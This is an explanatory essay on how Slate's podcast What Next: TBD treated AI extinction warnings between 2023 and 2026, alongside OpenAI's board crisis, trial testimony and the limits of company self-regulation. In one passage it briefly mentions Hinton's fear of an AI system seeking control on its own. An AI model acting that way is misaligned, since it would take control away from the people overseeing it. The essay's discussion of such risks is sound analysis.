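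More about Altman's dismissal came out in court in 2026, in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever had already confirmed in October 2025, in the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, that he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. According to Fortune (2026), the memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever later regretted his part in the dismissal and signed a letter supporting Altman's return.

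Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no. Altman denied any intention to deceive the directors and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury rejected the lawsuit in May. But Musk's claim was about OpenAI's change of purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his board.

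Hao's own explanation has a different emphasis. According to Big Think's account of her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, the dismissal resulted from an ideological rift over whether private capital would interfere with OpenAI's mission. The rift was real and probably made each side quicker to distrust the other. But the directors' own statements are mostly about honesty and oversight, and they give little support to the idea of a moral war between doomers and optimists.

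They do support Hao's judgement of the board. A board that oversees a company on the public's behalf relies on what the chief executive reports, and some of the disputed information was about safety. This is compatible with WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal, because directors can stop trusting what they are told about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

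### Whether self-regulation has failed

On the show, Hao described OpenAI's structure as an experiment in the best possible form of self-regulation, "and it still fell apart". She said this added to the mounting evidence that self-regulation doesn't work.

Two former OpenAI board members came to agree with Hao. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that they had joined the board with cautious optimism, but that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". McCauley testified in 2026 that there had been growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the commercial side. At the same hearing, which The Mendocino Voice (2026) covered, former safety employee Rosie Campbell said OpenAI decided in 2024 to dissolve her team, which prepared for the risks of highly capable AI, and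 another that worked on keeping such systems under human control.

OpenAI kept part of the structure. It finished converting its commercial arm in October 2025, but ABC7 News reported during the trial that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still governed the company. The foundation's chairman also chaired the company's board. Any director who considers dismissing Altman also knows that after the board fired him in 2023, he was reinstated within days and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

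One company's failure could be due to a bad design or a badly handled dismissal. Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, is a second case, and its record in 2026 is mixed. In February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed training its next model to improve security and alignment. The delay is evidence against Hao's unqualified claim that self-regulation doesn't work, since a company under heavy competitive pressure held itself back. But Anthropic had also withdrawn a promise when it chose to, and no outsider could have forced it to keep the promise or to delay training. Toner and McCauley's claim that self-governance is unreliable fits both decisions better than Hao's.

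Hao wanted lawmakers to step in but was wary of their approach. She complained to Hendrix that officials always consulted the AI companies first and everyone else only if they had time. She thought this had shaped President Biden's executive order on AI, which combined anti-discrimination rules, which she supported, with measures based on existential risk, which she did not. By 2025 she considered new federal legislation unlikely and put more hope in local campaigns against data centres and in lawsuits by artists, writers and families. Such pressure can delay construction or cost a company money, but it would not have helped OpenAI's directors with their main complaint, that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them.

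## The weight given to extinction risk and the host's own skepticism

*What Next: TBD* covered AI often in 2023 but seldom discussed extinction. Between 24 March and the end of the year, Slate released at least 76 new episodes, 17 of them wholly or partly about AI. Existential risk definitely came up in two of those, the interviews with Whittaker and Hao, and both guests criticized the warnings.

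The table lists the 17 episodes and one repeat. A blank in the last column means Slate did not mention existential risk in the episode's description, though someone may still have raised it on air.

| Date in 2023 | Episode | Guest | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Tesla's Full Self-Driving Woes | Faiz Siddiqui, *Washington Post* reporter | |
| 31 March | When A.I. Denies Your Health Care | Casey Ross, technology correspondent at STAT | |
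| 21 April | Will A.I. Close Off the Internet? | Mike Isaac, *New York Times* reporter | |
| 30 April | Is Your Uber Drivers' Pay Rigged? | Veena Dubal, law professor, with Sergio Avedian | |
| 5 May | What the Writers' Strike Is Really About | Michelle Dean, television writer and journalist; Anousha Sakoui, *Los Angeles Times* writer | |
| 12 May | Who's Afraid of A.I.? | Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation | Whittaker criticised the warnings |
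| 4 June | Tech's Newest Trillion Dollar Company | Don Clark, freelance reporter | |
| 11 June | Are You Ready For A.I. Generated Actors? | Heather Tal Murphy, Slate writer | |
| 16 June | Reddit's Rolling Blackouts | Sarah Needleman, *Wall Street Journal* reporter | |
| 2 July | Turning Your Face Into Your Ticket | Geoffrey Fowler, *Washington Post* columnist | |
| 28 July | Washington vs. A.I. | Makena Kelly, politics reporter at The Verge; Don Beyer, US representative from Virginia | |
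| 27 October | Self-Driving Cars Crash Into Reality | David Zipper, visiting fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School | |
| 3 November | Biden Goes After AI | Cecilia Kang, *New York Times* reporter | |
| 12 November | Will A.I. Take My Job? | Will Sommer, *Washington Post* media reporter | |
| 17 November | How Deepfake Porn Infected a School | Julie Jargon, *Wall Street Journal* columnist | |
| 21 November | Inside OpenAI's Implosion | Mike Isaac, *New York Times* reporter | |
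| 1 December | A Moral War for A.I. | Karen Hao, contributing writer at *The Atlantic* | Hao explained it and doubted it |
| 31 December | Who's Afraid of A.I.? (repeat) | Meredith Whittaker | As on 12 May |

The list may be incomplete. It has no episodes from before 24 March, and none between 28 July and 18 August, the date of Slate's *How Crypto Fails Sex Workers* (2023). The count also depends on whether it includes the Uber, Reddit and writers' strike episodes, which were only partly about AI.

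An interview about chatbots with Alex Kantrowitz, host of the *Big Technology* podcast, falls outside the period. Slate's *Let's Talk, Chatbots* (2022) dates the interview to 9 December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and names Emily Peck as the host.

### What the show covered instead

Most of these episodes were about people already affected by AI. In March, Ross described elderly patients who lost coverage for necessary care because private Medicare insurers relied on software to decide how much they needed. Dubal and Avedian discussed how an unexplained algorithm could give two gig workers standing side by side different offers for the same job. In November, Jargon reported on girls at a New Jersey high school whose pictures someone had taken from social media and turned into fake pornography.

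Jobs were another regular subject. Slate's *Will A.I. Take My Job?* is about a review website where new bylines suddenly appeared while the newsroom was negotiating with management. Nobody could find much about the new contributors, and the staff wondered whether they were real people.

Slate uses the word "existential" once in its descriptions of the 17 episodes. In October, after Cruise had taken all its driverless cars off the road, Slate asked whether this was an existential threat to the self-driving industry.

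Extinction warnings did not displace coverage of present-day harms on *What Next: TBD*. Whittaker's complaint about distraction therefore doesn't apply to this show, though it may have been a fair description of the rest of the press.

None of the known guests argued that AI could cause human extinction, partly because the show usually interviews journalists. Journalists made at least 15 of the 20 guest appearances in these episodes, and none of the appearances was by a researcher at a leading AI laboratory. Journalists were also the usual guests on episodes about bedbugs, moon landings and cancer drugs. A show that mostly interviews journalists will feature few scientists arguing for their own views, whatever its producers think of those views.

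But the show did make exceptions. Whittaker came on as an advocate to argue that the public was afraid of the wrong thing, and no advocate for the other side followed her. Listeners therefore heard the case for alarm only in its critics' summaries, and nobody who held that view was there to correct Hao's summary of it in December.

### The July episode on Washington

"Washington vs. A.I." was the first known episode after the extinction statement to deal with how governments should control AI. Meta, Google, OpenAI and other companies had just signed safety commitments at the White House, and Senate leader Chuck Schumer had introduced a framework for legislation. Slate puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the commitments. The episode's main question was whether the government could keep up with the technology.

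That question matters to both camps, because slow legislators are a problem for anyone who wants rules on biased software and a bigger one for anyone who thinks the technology could become uncontrollable. It is unclear from Slate's description which danger the government was supposed to keep up with. Beyer and Kelly could have talked about extinction, as could Kang in November, since President Biden's executive order contained measures based on existential risk.

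### No episode on the extinction statement

WIRED's podcast *Gadget Lab* discussed the extinction statement within two days of its publication on 30 May. A search found no *What Next: TBD* episode about it.

The show's next episode, on 2 June, was about parents who post their children's lives online. The 4 June episode was about Nvidia, the chip company whose share price had soared in the AI boom. Slate names Peck as the host of both. Later in June, the show covered AI-generated actors and a protest by Reddit users against the site's plan to charge for data that AI companies had been using for free.

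The producers could move quickly when they thought a story deserved it, so slow production does not explain the omission. When the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon on a Wednesday in June, the show released an episode about it that Friday. In November it covered Altman's dismissal within four days, in a Tuesday episode outside its usual schedule.

They may have felt they had already covered the subject with Whittaker. But this time the heads of the leading laboratories had signed the statement, and a show about technology and power had good reason to ask them why they were still building AI. Slate's daily programme, *What Next*, could have covered the statement separately.

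### What O'Leary said

Few of O'Leary's remarks about AI risk are known. Among the AI episodes from March to June, Slate credits her as host of the ones on Tesla and AI-generated actors, and Peck as host of three others. O'Leary's fullest comments on AI risk come from the December interview with Hao.

Those comments show that she was skeptical of AI companies. In her introduction she called self-regulation "almost painfully naive", given the money at stake, and described the OpenAI dispute as "a morality play for the industry". She pressed Hao on whether Altman had come out of it with more power. She also said that on a recent trip to San Francisco, every other poster or billboard seemed to be for an AI company. She found it hard to tell how transformative AI really was because so little of the technology was open to inspection.

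O'Leary's words do not support the further claim that she distrusted the motives behind the extinction warnings, though other critics, including Bender, did. She used the label "AI doomers", which can be dismissive, but she paired it with "techno optimists" and promised listeners an explanation of what the doomers were "really afraid of", which presents their fear as sincere.

O'Leary took no position on whether AI could wipe out humanity. She asked Hao to explain existential risk and day-to-day risk to someone outside Silicon Valley, giving the two equal weight in her question. Hao spent a little over two minutes on the first and about one minute on the second, then compared the two camps. When Hao called the idea of intelligent machines a quagmire, O'Leary said, "Right, like what is intelligence?" This was the closest she came to doubting the danger, but it is weak evidence of her own opinion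 because she was helping Hao finish a thought.

O'Leary did not follow up on the extinction scenario. She observed instead that any tech product reflects the people who built it, including their biases and the gaps in their knowledge, and then asked about the all-male OpenAI board.

Her observation explains well why a hiring tool might reject women, because its designers chose the data and the goal. It explains less about the danger Hinton fears, a system that seeks control on its own, because a more diverse board would not necessarily prevent that. Still, the people in charge decide how much to test a system and when to release it, so who they are matters to both dangers.

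Her skepticism about self-regulation is also compatible with believing the warnings. The pause letter's signers did not rely on the companies' own restraint either. If superintelligence is dangerous, companies that cannot regulate themselves make it more dangerous. O'Leary gave listeners a reason to distrust the people building AI, whether or not those listeners accept the case for extinction risk.

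### The Skynet line and the repeat

The most dismissive remark connected with the show, that the fight for the future "doesn't look like war with Skynet", comes from Slate's unsigned description of the Whittaker episode. The line summarises Whittaker's argument. Nobody has attributed it to O'Leary, and she probably did not conduct the interview.

Slate reran the episode with the same description on 31 December, when the staff were on holiday and revisiting what they called some of the year's "biggest, strangest, and best stories". The other two repeats that week were about pedestrian deaths and Twitter's blue check marks, the latter with Stephen King as a guest. Choosing Whittaker's interview suggests that the team thought it was good radio, but not necessarily that they agreed with her.

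The choice affected the balance of the year's coverage. Whittaker's was the only AI interview that Slate repeated that week, so the case against the warnings aired a second time at the end of the year.

### Coverage from 2024 to 2026

The known later episodes keep the emphasis on harms and disputes already under way. The 5 January 2024 episode covered the *New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI and the news industry's determination to get paid. Of about 20 episodes that spring, only "Meet the Trump Campaign's A.I. Guy" had a title that was plainly about AI, according to Slate. In December the show examined software that scans schoolchildren's devices for signs of suicide risk, and the false alarms and loss of privacy it brings.

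By 2025 the show was also examining whether the AI business made financial sense. In September, Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and podcaster, discussed whether the AI bubble was bursting, and Slate reran the episode at the end of the year. Slate joked in the episode description that AI can supposedly do everything "except feasibly turn a profit". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book-length case for the extinction warnings by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also came out in September, but no episode about it turned up.

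An investment bubble in AI would not show that the technology is safe, because companies can lose money while building very capable systems. A crash could slow development by cutting off funds for computing, which would give safety researchers more time, but whether the danger is real is a separate question.

In January 2026 the show returned to sexual deepfakes with Jason Koebler, a founder of the technology news site 404 Media. In 2023 the victims had been girls at one school. Now users of X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress adults and children in pictures at what Slate called "an astonishing rate". This is a good argument for the show's attention to present-day harms, because a problem it had covered early became much larger. Another January episode was about whether chatbots were ready to advise doctors, who were already using AI to take notes.

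Around March 2026 the show discussed AI in combat with the political scientist Steven Feldstein and AI in immigration enforcement with Representative Summer Lee. Lee worried about evidence of bias and an industry spending millions of dollars to stay unregulated. The combat episode is the closest of the later ones to the 2023 warnings, since Hinton had also worried about bad actors using AI to kill. That spring the show also covered the trial between Elon Musk and Altman, and Slate suggested that the outcome might depend on which man people disliked more.

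The balance therefore does not appear to have shifted towards existential risk, although the range of present-day subjects grew to include war, medicine and finance. The evidence is much thinner than for 2023. Slate published 107 episodes in 2025 alone, and only a small fraction of them are known. None of the known episodes covers superintelligence or the departures from OpenAI's safety staff, but the best-known of those departures came in mid-May 2024, just after the list of spring titles ends. The known episodes also stop well before Anthropic announced its delay in November 2026, so they provide no evidence of how the podcast handled that year's debate over slowing AI down.
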